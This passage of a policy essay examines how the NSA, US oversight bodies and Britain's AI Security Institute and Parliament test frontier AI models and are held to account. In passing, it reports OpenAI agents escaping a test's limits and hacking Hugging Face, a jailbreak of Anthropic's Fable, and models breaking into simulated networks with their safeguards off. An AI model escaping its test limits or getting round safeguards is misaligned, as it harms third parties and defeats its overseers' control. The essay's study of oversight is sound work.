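A developer that thinks the NSA has labelled its model unfairly couldn't sue merely because the agency had failed to follow Order 14409, since section 5(c) rules that out. The developer could try the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts generally review an agency's action under that Act only if it is final and has legal consequences. The government would point out that the label has none, since developers remain free to release covered models. If the Commerce Department then relied on the label to require an export licence, the developer would face a clear legal consequence, but export law excludes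 most review under the Act.

If a judge did take the case, she could read the classified test records in private and ask why the NSA had treated two similar models differently, a question courts are good at handling. But the government might invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence that would endanger national security and can end a lawsuit. The judge would also probably hear only cases in which the NSA had overrated a model's danger, because the company would have a reason to sue. No one would sue over a model whose danger the NSA had underrated, since the company would have no reason to object and a hospital attacked months later would not know that a label was missing.

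Judges on the special court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance are used to secret evidence, but their cases concern surveillance, and the NSA doesn't need a warrant to test a product.

### Requests for records

Anyone can ask the NSA for its threshold under the Freedom of Information Act, but the NSA can refuse because the threshold is classified. A 1959 law also lets it withhold information about its functions and activities, even if unclassified. A requester can sue, but judges rarely overrule an agency on whether information is properly classified. Protect Democracy had little success obtaining the White House's testing framework, even though it was not classified.

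People who want records are more likely to get them when Congress has already ordered their release. After Snowden's leaks, Congress told the government to review important rulings of the surveillance court and publish what it could. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, says the public learned from these rulings how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She thinks their publication also proves that the government can release more than it usually admits.

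Even this route has become slower. In November 2026 the privacy group EPIC sued the office of the director of national intelligence over a ruling whose release was 72 days overdue, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the surveillance law that the ruling concerned (Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The order gives the NSA no publication deadline for the AI benchmark.

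### Overseers built for other mistakes

On Bovens's three conditions, and given the state of each overseer in late 2026, the NSA's possible forums compare as follows.

| Overseer | Information | Debate | Consequences | Could it find a bad threshold? | Could it find uneven application? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Strong if they ask | Strong, behind closed doors | Strong: budgets, laws, Senate vote on the director | Only with expert help | Yes |
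| NSA inspector general | Strong | Fair: can question staff and report | Weak: recommendations only | Possibly | Yes |
| Government Accountability Office | Doubtful at the NSA, better at its civilian partners | Fair: agencies normally answer its findings | Weak: relies on Congress | Possibly | Unlikely without NSA records |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Weak without a quorum | Weak | Weak: advice only | No | No |
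| Courts | Strong, but only if a case survives | Strong, on the same condition | Strong, on the same condition | Unlikely | Possibly, if a developer sues |
| Public, through records requests | Very weak | None | None, beyond a suit for the records | No | No |

Only the committees meet all three conditions without needing someone else to bring a case. They are also the busiest of these bodies and have no duty to check the agency.

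The weaknesses have a common history. In the mid-1970s Senate investigators found that the NSA had been reading Americans' telegrams and that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. Congress responded by setting up the intelligence committees and the surveillance court. It wrote the covert action rules with secret wars in mind, and created the privacy board because it feared counterterrorism would go too far. In each case Congress worried that an agency would do something illegal or outrageous to somebody, so the overseers look for a breach of the law, a victim and an official who gave the order.

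The NSA could set a bad threshold without anyone breaking the law. Suppose it counts a model as covered only if the model can break into a network without any human help, but criminals turn out to do most damage with models that need a little help. The victims of those attacks wouldn't know that the test exists. Malik and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between two kinds of oversight. Legislators can act like a police patrol and look for trouble, or they can rely on a fire alarm and wait until someone complains. They prefer to wait because it takes less effort. But a threshold that is too high prompts no complaints, so someone would have to go looking for the problem.

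Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are partial exceptions, because auditors have long examined whether programmes work as well as whether they are legal. But inspectors general have lost much of their protection, and the NSA can dispute the GAO's access.

### The double black box

In her 2025 book and the Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, Deeks gives the best-known account of why AI makes secret government harder to oversee. National security decisions already form one black box, because classification hides them and courts usually defer to the executive. Many AI systems form another, because even their programmers can't say how the systems reached a particular answer. When an agency uses such a system in secret work, even insiders can't fully explain the decisions that are hidden from outsiders.

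The public cannot check classified policy, so it relies on others to do so, whom Deeks calls secrecy surrogates. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. AI makes each of their jobs harder. A lawyer can ask an official why he chose a target, but she can't question an algorithm in the same way or easily trace the data that a contractor used to train it. Power moves from lawyers to engineers, whose choices about what a system should prioritise may settle legal questions without anybody noticing. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the developer and the developer can blame the user. Deeks recalls a case that didn't involve AI, in which the office of the director of national intelligence misunderstood how an NSA surveillance tool worked and misinformed the surveillance court about it.

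Deeks therefore wants less traditional surrogates to help check security agencies, especially foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies. The government needs their expertise, data or infrastructure, which gives them leverage, and many of them can keep secrets. She also wants Congress to pass a statute regulating high-risk national security AI, and suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

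Patel agrees about the problem but questions some of the proposed solutions. She doubts that companies would restrain the agencies, since companies lobby for more military AI and may be careless or untruthful about their own systems. She also objects that laws on covert action and war assume separate events that an agency can report one by one, whereas a military AI system may run in the background all day. Somebody would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs to report to Congress, and legislators and their staff may not be able to evaluate what they receive.

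Secrecy is as much a problem when an agency judges AI as when it uses AI, but the opacity of the models matters less. An overseer who wants to know why a system picked a target has to understand its reasoning, whereas checking a hacking test requires knowing only what the model did, and another team can rerun the test. Nguyen's warning still applies, since results depend heavily on the tools and time that testers allow, but testers can record those. If the NSA used another AI system to grade the results, however, overseers would again face both the secrecy and the opacity that Deeks describes.

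Responsibility is also clearer because the order names the NSA's director as the person who decides, so he can't easily blame a contractor for the threshold. Patel's objection about constant background activity is much weaker here, because each label is a separate decision with a date.

Companies are in a different position here from the one Patel had in mind. The NSA judges their models, which they know better than anyone, and they also supply the government. A developer whose model the NSA judged too harshly would have good reason to object, as Anthropic did publicly over the export restriction in June, but it has no reason to report that the NSA has been too lenient with it. Surrogates that depend on the agency's goodwill will tend to speak up only when their own interests suffer. The companies in VandeHei's account also kept the government's secret for months, and they welcomed the public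 warning and guidance on encryption that the NSA eventually issued.

Allies may be a more useful check. British government testers examine many of the same models, and if they judged one very differently, American officials would have to consider why. The public would learn of the disagreement only if somebody published it.

### Six countries compared

In an October 2026 study, Malik and colleagues asked whether any legislature could review its own government's decision to release an autonomous cyber weapon, software that can begin attacks without a human approving each one. They read the laws governing oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They scored each body on whether it has a legal right to classified material, can compel evidence, can meet in closed session, can publish findings, and has a remit that covers AI or cyber operations.

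Of the six committees, all but India's defence committee did well on access and closed sessions, but the same laws limit what they can review. Australia's committee may not review particular past, present or planned operations. France withholds information about current operations and the instructions that authorised them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it has ended. Germany's panel covers the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Malik and colleagues conclude that access and operational review trade off against each other. Governments let legislators see secrets on the understanding that they would not interfere with operations in progress.

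By this count, only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation while it was going on, and only if the government ran the operation under intelligence law instead of military law.

The study proposes that a government should notify its oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the weapon and weighed the likely harm. Legislators could then question the technical staff who did the review, because the researchers think people find it harder to lie under questioning than to write a false memo. The minister could postpone a full review during the operation but would have to give reasons and allow the review afterwards. Canadian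 law already has a similar rule about delays. The researchers admit that nobody has tested whether questioning would work as they expect.

The scores deserve some caution. The researchers assigned them themselves and had three separate instances of a language model repeat the exercise, which Malik and colleagues say is no substitute for a second human coder. The instances' scores agreed well with one another overall (a Fleiss kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly on the power to compel evidence (0.24). They matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 percent of cases, though they also indicated that just one of the six bodies could receive such a notice.

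A bigger limitation is that the scores measure what the law allows rather than how oversight works in practice. The American system was the only one to pass the test, yet Malik and colleagues write that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, before it was deployed. American law already provided for reports on covert actions at the time.

Their main finding applies only loosely to the NSA's benchmark. Testing a commercial model is not an operation, so a rule against reviewing operations shouldn't prevent a committee from examining the tests. But the NSA has reportedly used a version of Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, and it could argue that details of how it tests such models would reveal how it uses them. The proposed notice would not cover the benchmark, because it is limited to offensive weapons. But a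 similar deadline would suit the NSA's labels, since there should be few of them and each requires a decision by the director.

### What a closed committee can learn

Supporters of the NSA's role have a good answer to the complaint about secrecy, because an intelligence committee's staff could read the threshold, the test questions, every model's score and any objection from CISA. The public never learned that much from CAISI, and even Biden's unfinished reporting rule would have kept the companies' answers confidential. If accountability depends on someone outside the executive branch knowing enough to ask hard questions, a few cleared legislators may do better than thousands of people commenting on a summary.

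Congress can also question civilian agencies, and can do so in private when a company's secrets are at stake. The fair comparison is therefore between a committee that oversees the NSA and one that oversees CAISI. The NSA committee has the advantage of cleared staff, secure rooms and long practice with secret programmes, but the CAISI committee can talk publicly about most of what it learns.

Legislators who oversee an agency need to be able to speak publicly about what they learn, because knowledge alone may change nothing. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be stunned and angry when they found out about the government's secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant. He couldn't use what he knew to persuade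 voters, and few of his colleagues had reason to spend time on a problem their voters had never heard of. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

Classifying an AI threshold also makes it harder for a committee to get outside advice. Many of the people who could say whether a hacking test is any good work at universities and private security firms, and the committee can't show them the threshold unless they have clearances. A senator who reads the NSA's threshold and suspects it is wrong would have to rely on a small cleared staff and the NSA's own experts. NIST avoided this problem by holding an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard.

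## Can the British Parliament hold the AI Security Institute to account?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body, should be easier for the British Parliament to oversee than the NSA is for Congress. The institute belongs to a civilian department, publishes many of its results and answers to ministers who sit in Parliament. However, the committee that has followed it longest can't routinely read secret papers. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can, but the institute was not on its agreed list of bodies to examine when ministers began reviewing that list in 2026.

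### Two changes without a vote

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, while the House of Commons was in recess. On 24 February, the day MPs returned, he told them in a written statement, which involves no debate or vote. In it, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it had focused on security from the start.

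Some of the work was new, though. On the same day, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in a letter that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He had also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's scientists were already working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. They also drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

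Kyle assured Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department in July 2026, and the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not say what happened to the programmes Kyle had named. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

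Ministers announced this move in a written statement too, as Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. This time members of the House of Lords asked an urgent question, which obliges a minister to answer in person. Lionel Tarassenko warned that reorganising could take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The questions it reported covered money, strategy and delay, but not who would scrutinise the institute after the move.

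Ministers could make both changes alone because no Act of Parliament established the institute. They have shown little interest in passing one. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. For example, the medicines regulator would check a program that reads hospital scans. When asked three months later about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) described the institute's commitment to scientific research.

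An institute without powers can do less harm, so it has less to account for. But Parliament also has no law to amend if it dislikes what a minister does with the institute. British prime ministers can usually rearrange departments without a vote, as Burnham did when he abolished a science ministry, so this lack of control has little to do with security.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 should give the public a right to request information from the institute, because the Act covers government departments and the institute is part of one. Parliament deliberately exempted the research funding agency ARIA from the Act when creating it in 2022, but has made no such exception for the institute. Officials can still refuse many requests. The Act fully exempts information that came from GCHQ or relates to it, which would cover much of the institute's correspondence with the National Cyber Security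 Centre. Before withholding other information to protect national security or companies' commercial interests, officials must weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

### Which committee should ask?

Most Commons select committees, which consist of backbench MPs from several parties, examine the work of one department. The Commons appointed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to examine the department that Burnham has since abolished. The committee also checks that policy across government rests on sound scientific evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*. It can therefore still argue that the institute falls within its remit.

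Other committees can now also claim a role in scrutinising the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. The Business and Trade Committee scrutinises the business department, while the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally scrutinises the Cabinet Office. Having several committees could help if one loses interest, but each could also assume that another is reading the institute's technical reports.

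The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has members from both Houses and looks at security policy across departments. It could, for instance, ask whether ministers act on the institute's warnings. But like the departmental committees, it isn't equipped to handle classified material routinely. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that only the ISC has the computer systems, storage and vetted staff to do so.

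MPs can scrutinise much of the institute's work without a vetted adviser, for example by asking how testers chose their questions. Scrutiny is harder when a test depends on intelligence. Suppose the National Cyber Security Centre learns that a hostile state is using AI to attack water companies by a particular method, and the institute builds a test around that method. If a new model does well on the test and the institute decides not to warn anyone, Onwurah's committee could ask the minister why, but it could not routinely read the intelligence that would show whether the answer was reasonable.

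### The ISC's missing list entries

The two Houses appoint the ISC's nine members from the prime minister's nominations. The committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with four intelligence or security units in the Cabinet Office, Home Office and Ministry of Defence. A memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister lists these seven bodies. When the government proposed the arrangement, it promised Parliament that the committee would oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities, and a minister said the memorandum would be easy to change. By December 2025 nobody had updated it in 12 years, although ministers had added the National Cyber Force by letter in 2020.

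Since 2018, under a policy called the Fusion Doctrine, the government has given security work to teams in departments without much of a security tradition, including those for business and education. The ISC objects that these teams fall outside the list of bodies it oversees, and that the committees responsible for them can't scrutinise them fully.

The ISC could ask the National Cyber Security Centre about its part in any joint work with the institute, since the centre belongs to GCHQ. It could also ask Defence Intelligence, but the memorandum does not list the defence laboratory and covers only the Homeland Security Group within the Home Office. The ISC could therefore oversee only some of the institute's partners, and it would have no agreed right to question the institute itself.

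Moving the institute into the Cabinet Office does not solve this, even though the ISC already oversees two units there. The government once moved the Investment Security Unit, which checks whether foreign investments threaten national security, into one of them, the National Security Secretariat, but left the Business and Trade Committee to scrutinise the investment team. The ISC says it has never had an adequate explanation of how that committee could do this without regular access to classified information. In July 2026 Burnham moved the team again, to the new business department. This returned it to the department the committee follows but did not give the committee access to classified information.

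The ISC maintains that it may oversee all intelligence and security activity, whether or not the memorandum lists the body responsible. The renaming strengthens its claim to oversee the institute, since Kyle told Parliament that the staff worked on "serious AI risks with security implications". A minister could reply that testing a company's product for dangerous abilities is research, not spying. That argument is reasonable for "intelligence" but weaker for "security", which the government chose to put in the institute's name.

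### Staff on the wrong payroll

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) might not have had time to examine the institute even if it had a clear right to do so. In 2013 ministers agreed that the committee needed the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. By the 2024–25 financial year the Cabinet Office had cut this to 9 staff and £1.425 million. Over the same period the National Security Secretariat grew from just over 100 people to more than 233, and the combined annual spending of the bodies the committee oversees rose by £3 billion. The committee says it was at times unable to perform its statutory functions.

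The Cabinet Office also employs the committee's staff, although the committee oversees part of the Cabinet Office. Both sides agreed in 2013 that this was untenable. Officials promised safeguards until the committee could leave the department, but the committee says in its report that they have "completely ignored" those promises in recent years and that its staff came under exceptional pressure. If the committee also oversaw the AI institute, it would have another Cabinet Office body to criticise while the Cabinet Office still controlled the committee's budget.

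The government has begun to fix this. In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) confirmed in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) that it had received a short-term increase in staff and was recruiting. Lewis (2026), a former chairman of the ISC, recorded in *Cabinet Office* that two months later Darren Jones, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs he was considering whether someone else should employ the committee's staff. By April the government was reviewing the memorandum, and Jarvis (2026) noted in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the prime minister and the committee would both have to agree to any change. These terms are better than those the committee had for the previous decade, though the government can still delay an agreement by not offering one.

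The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) would in any case be slow to scrutinise AI. It began an inquiry into the intelligence agencies' foreign partnerships in October 2019 but did not publish the report until December 2023, partly because the agencies and the government caused long delays. After Parliament was dissolved in May 2024, the committee had no members for more than six months. If an AI inquiry took as long as the partnerships inquiry, most people would have stopped using the models it examined by the time the committee reported.

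The prime minister also decides whether a report contains material that would harm the agencies' work if published, and the committee must remove any such material. It marks each cut with asterisks so readers know something is missing.

### The adviser who would not appear

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had a dispute with the government over whether it could question the prime minister's National Security Adviser, the official at the centre of security policy. Holders of the post had always been willing to give evidence since it began in 2010. They had all been civil servants, but in November 2024 the government appointed Jonathan Powell as a special adviser, which is a political appointment. Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, refused to let the committee question Powell, arguing that special advisers did not normally give evidence.

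The government also stopped giving the committee the agendas of the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers that decides security policy. Previous governments had shared them since 2013. The agendas would show the committee whether ministers had discussed AI, but not what they decided.

Matt Western, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that under the government's own guidance, ministers were presumed to agree to such requests, including those for special advisers. Rowe, in *Call for National Security Strategy evidence rebuffed*, quotes him as saying that the refusal set "a worrying precedent". Wilson, in *Effective Parliamentary Scrutiny of Foreign, Defence and Security Policy*, argued that the government could not use its own choice of employment contract to block scrutiny. That seems right, because if the argument worked for Powell, a prime minister could shield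 the head of the AI institute in the same way.

McFadden gave in on 19 June 2025. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) records him confirming at a hearing on 14 July that Powell would appear. No adviser had appeared since February 2023. Western wanted a date in early September, but McFadden said he was "not the keeper of his diary". Asked who was in overall charge of national security policy, McFadden named the prime minister, then said several ministers had responsibilities of their own.

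Powell does not appear among the witnesses in UK Parliament's *The National Security Strategy*, which lists the inquiry's later hearings up to January 2026. The committee heard instead from ministers, a deputy adviser and outside experts, including a retired air force officer who worked on AI for an aerospace company. Powell may have met members in private or spoken to another inquiry. Still, the committee needed months of public argument to get even a promise about one witness, and it has no access to secret material in this field.

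The House of Commons has a stronger tool, the Humble Address, through which MPs vote to formally ask the Crown for documents. On 4 February 2026 it used one to demand papers about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. The government published two batches, in March and June. In November, Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told the ISC that more would follow and that officials would refer possible national security redactions to the committee. The Commons could demand the institute's unpublished test results in the same way, and the ISC could then see the sensitive parts without waiting for a new memorandum. But a majority of MPs would have to vote for the demand, and they are much more likely to do so over a political scandal than over a technical report.

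### What committees have asked about AI

Parliament has examined AI often since the institute was renamed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan. The Business and Trade Committee has examined AI's effects on business and work, and heard from three ministers in July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In November the committee published a report on AI safety. This activity fits Andrew Neal's finding that British committees have done more work on security over the decades. However, most of the recent AI inquiries were about AI companies and government policy, and used the institute as a source of evidence.

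In September Onwurah wrote to Narayan after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether developers had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected to the chair of ARIA taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while staying in post. She promised to publish the answers. Her questions about policy were good, but she did not ask how well the institute had done its own job.

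The Business and Trade Committee asked the AI Security Institute for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute was changing departments that summer and may simply have been disorganised. The exchange is a fairly good example of a public body that doesn't feel much pressure to meet MPs, but a poor example of security work escaping debate, because nothing in it involved secrets.

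On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the other committees question the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without people involved. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham answered by reading from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. In the letter, the institute warned that how far this would go was highly uncertain. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government published the letter that afternoon.

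MPs got the institute's frank advice to the prime minister within a day of his receiving it, which is far more than Congress has been able to publish about the NSA's benchmark. But Burnham chose to disclose it, and the chairs first heard the key passages as he read them out, so they could hardly prepare questions. The institute's two directors had given the advice in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), but neither was the witness that day.

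### Publishing is only the first step

The day after that hearing, the institute published a report on two OpenAI models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. With these details, an outside expert could judge how far the result applied to attacks on a real company.

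This is strong evidence against the idea that a security label leads to secrecy. Nearly two years after the renaming, the AI Security Institute was publishing detailed findings about American models, while its American counterpart, whose name referred to standards and innovation, had stopped. A US senator who wanted a government's public assessment of those models would have had to rely on Britain's. The security label changed what the institute studied and whom it worked with, but ministers left it in a civilian department with scientific staff who publish, and those arrangements seem to have mattered more.

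Legislators can also use the institute's publications to question ministers. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records, for example, that in a Lords debate in January 2026 a peer pressed ministers by citing the institute's warning that advanced AI could in the worst case lead to an "irreversible loss of control".

Still, the institute decides what to publish, and readers can't tell what it has left out. In the OpenAI report, it agreed with the company's rating of the models as a critical cyber risk, so the report is weak evidence of what the institute would publish if a developer objected. The institute also depends on developers for early access, which gives it a reason not to anger them, although there is no evidence that it has withheld a finding for that reason.

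The Fable dispute shows what a committee could add. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Four days earlier the US government had restricted both models, and Anthropic was disputing the reason. The institute's testers were among the few people outside the company who could have judged how good the safeguards were. A committee could have asked what they had found before the launch, whether they had missed the jailbreak, and whether anyone in Washington had asked for their opinion. The institute had no duty to publish the answers, and it had little apparent reason to volunteer whether its testers had missed the jailbreak.

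The institute's new position in government raises similar questions. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it now sits in the same office as an AI Taskforce meant to use AI to boost growth and to spread it through public services. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who helped to establish the institute, would be both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Having somebody who understands the risks inside the taskforce is probably useful. But if the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the taskforce wanted civil servants to use, it would be telling colleagues in the same office that their plan was unsafe. As with CAISI and the White House, the pressure on a civilian tester may come less from the intelligence agencies than from a head of government who wants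 AI to succeed.

In Bovens's terms, the institute is good at providing information, and Parliament can debate and impose consequences but has seldom done either with the institute itself. Parliament could do most of what remains without new law or access to secrets. Onwurah's committee could summon the directors once a year and ask which models they had tested, which results they had withheld and at whose request. It would need the ISC only for the small part of the answer that was classified. Derek Twigg, an MP who sat on both the ISC and the Joint Committee in 2025, could have told his Joint Committee colleagues that a question was worth asking, but the Official Secrets Act would have stopped him from explaining why.

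## Why use security agencies at all, and what would make them accountable?

Many critics of the American arrangement accept that security agencies should help judge AI models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy concedes that governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion and on who has good relations with the White House. How far the government could limit that discretion depends on what security agencies contribute and how much of it must be secret.

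### The case for the NSA

A test of an AI model's hacking ability should resemble what attackers do, and intelligence agencies watch attackers at work. Suppose the NSA learns from intercepted messages that a foreign group can easily get into power companies' computers but then gets lost in their internal networks. A model that can map an unfamiliar network would help this group much more than one that writes convincing phishing emails, so the NSA could give network mapping more weight in its test. A university laboratory that relies on published accounts of old attacks might give phishing more weight instead.

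The NSA's staff also break into networks as part of their job, so they can tell whether an attack that works in a test would work outside it. They sometimes use the same skill for defence. For example, the NSA found and reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks whether software is genuine, which Microsoft fixed in January 2020. CAISI's budget is too small for it to hire many people that skilled.

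An unreleased frontier model is worth stealing, so whoever reviews it needs guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff, all of which the NSA already has. The NSA can also change a secret test within days of learning about a new attack method, whereas a civilian agency that had written its test into a rule might need months.

The test also needs protecting, because publishing it would let developers train models on the questions and could show attackers unfixed software flaws.

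Giving the NSA a formal role may make the agency easier to hold accountable. After the failure of Dual_EC_DRBG, outside experts could question only NIST, although the NSA had supplied the algorithm. If a civilian agency will rely on the NSA anyway, Congress is better off with a law or order that names the NSA's director as responsible.

This is a good argument, though the NSA's record of keeping secrets weakens it. The agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. An unknown group obtained EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and published it in April 2017. A month later, an attack that used the tool disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Secure buildings don't guarantee that secrets stay safe, and the agency's hacking has conflicted with its defensive work in practice.

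### Which tasks need a security agency

The case for using security agencies is most convincing for designing and running tests of AI systems' hacking ability. It doesn't extend to every danger from AI, since the NSA's work doesn't equip it to judge chemical risks.

Setting the threshold is partly technical. The NSA can say whether a model would let an ordinary criminal gang do what only governments could do before. But whether the public should accept that risk so that hospitals can have better defensive tools is a political judgment, and skill at hacking doesn't help much with it. The same is true of restricting a release, which requires weighing the danger against the harm to customers.

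The case for using security agencies is weakest when it comes to choosing trusted partners. The NSA may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, but deciding which bank gets a valuable product first is economic policy. De Mooy thinks the list of approved organisations, about 100 by August 2026, may be the most consequential part of the process.

One could therefore separate testing models from regulating them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes that CAISI supply test methods while other officials license and enforce. Similarly, the NSA could report what a model can do, and a civilian official could decide what to do about it and defend that decision in public. The official might simply defer to the NSA, as NIST did, and so would need their own expert staff. The foundation notes that an earlier bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI,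 ten times its present budget.

### A public threshold and a secret test

De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the review. The first is what makes a model "covered." She would keep technical details of the benchmark secret but publish the kinds of ability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure the NSA's director follows. A developer could then predict, before finishing a model's training, whether the government would want to review it.

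Her precedent is the export control of encryption. The government published limits on the length of encryption keys while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key is one of about a trillion. For much of the 1990s American companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys but generally needed a licence for anything much stronger. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on a network of ordinary workstations. Because the limit was public, everyone could see from his result that the permitted encryption was too weak to protect a bank. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions on commercial products.

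Companies also designed products around the published limit on encryption exports by making weak "export" versions of their software. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported this weak encryption and that attackers could force some browsers to use it. An AI developer could likewise tune a model to fall just short of the threshold.

A model's hacking ability is also much harder to state as a number than the length of a key. The obvious substitute is computing power, which a developer knows in advance. Biden's reporting rule, for example, used 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy would use computing power only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a little further training can add new ones. She also warns that danger increasingly comes from several models working together with tools and data, which a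 test of one model misses. The threshold would probably have to be described in words, with the secret test used to determine whether a particular model fits the description.

### Deadlines

De Mooy's second question is how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. The June order allows up to 30 days, but during the staged release of GPT-5.6, nobody outside government knew when the period started or what would justify extending it. She wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to name a legal power and explain why it applies. Every review would end in a written decision to let the release proceed, attach conditions to it, limit it, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law.

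American encryption exporters have worked under a similar rule for years. A company exporting certain encryption products sends the details to the Commerce Department and the NSA, and may ship after 30 days unless officials object. The NSA can evidently meet a deadline, although officials can pause the 30-day count while they wait for more information.

Reviews of foreign investment show how deadlines can slip. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, has 45 days to review a purchase and normally another 45 to investigate it. When time is short, companies often withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Refiling is voluntary, but a company that refuses risks a recommendation that the president block the deal. Companies filed 233 full notices in 2023 and withdrew about a quarter of them, mostly to file again.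 Any deadline for agencies governing AI would therefore need a limit on restarts.

Automatic release, which lets developers go ahead whenever the government misses its review deadline, has a different weakness. OpenAI proposed something like it in its June 2026 plan for federal regulation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity. An agency with too few testers would let dangerous models through without deciding to. It might also restrict models in the last week of each review just to be safe.

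### Reasons and appeals

De Mooy argues that the government should give a developer the decision, the evidence and the reasoning in writing, with only narrow redactions for national security. It should also tell the developer how to get the restriction lifted and let it appeal to a different authority. She describes these as minimum rights that companies already have in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. She overstates the protection under export controls, since any appeal from Anthropic would have gone to a subordinate of the official who signed the letter.

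Foreign investment review offers a better precedent. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind-farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the government should have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply. The court did not require officials to reveal classified evidence, nor did it question the president's judgment about the threat. Ralls and the government later settled. Security reviews continued without any obvious harm, which suggests that officials can give at least some of their reasons.

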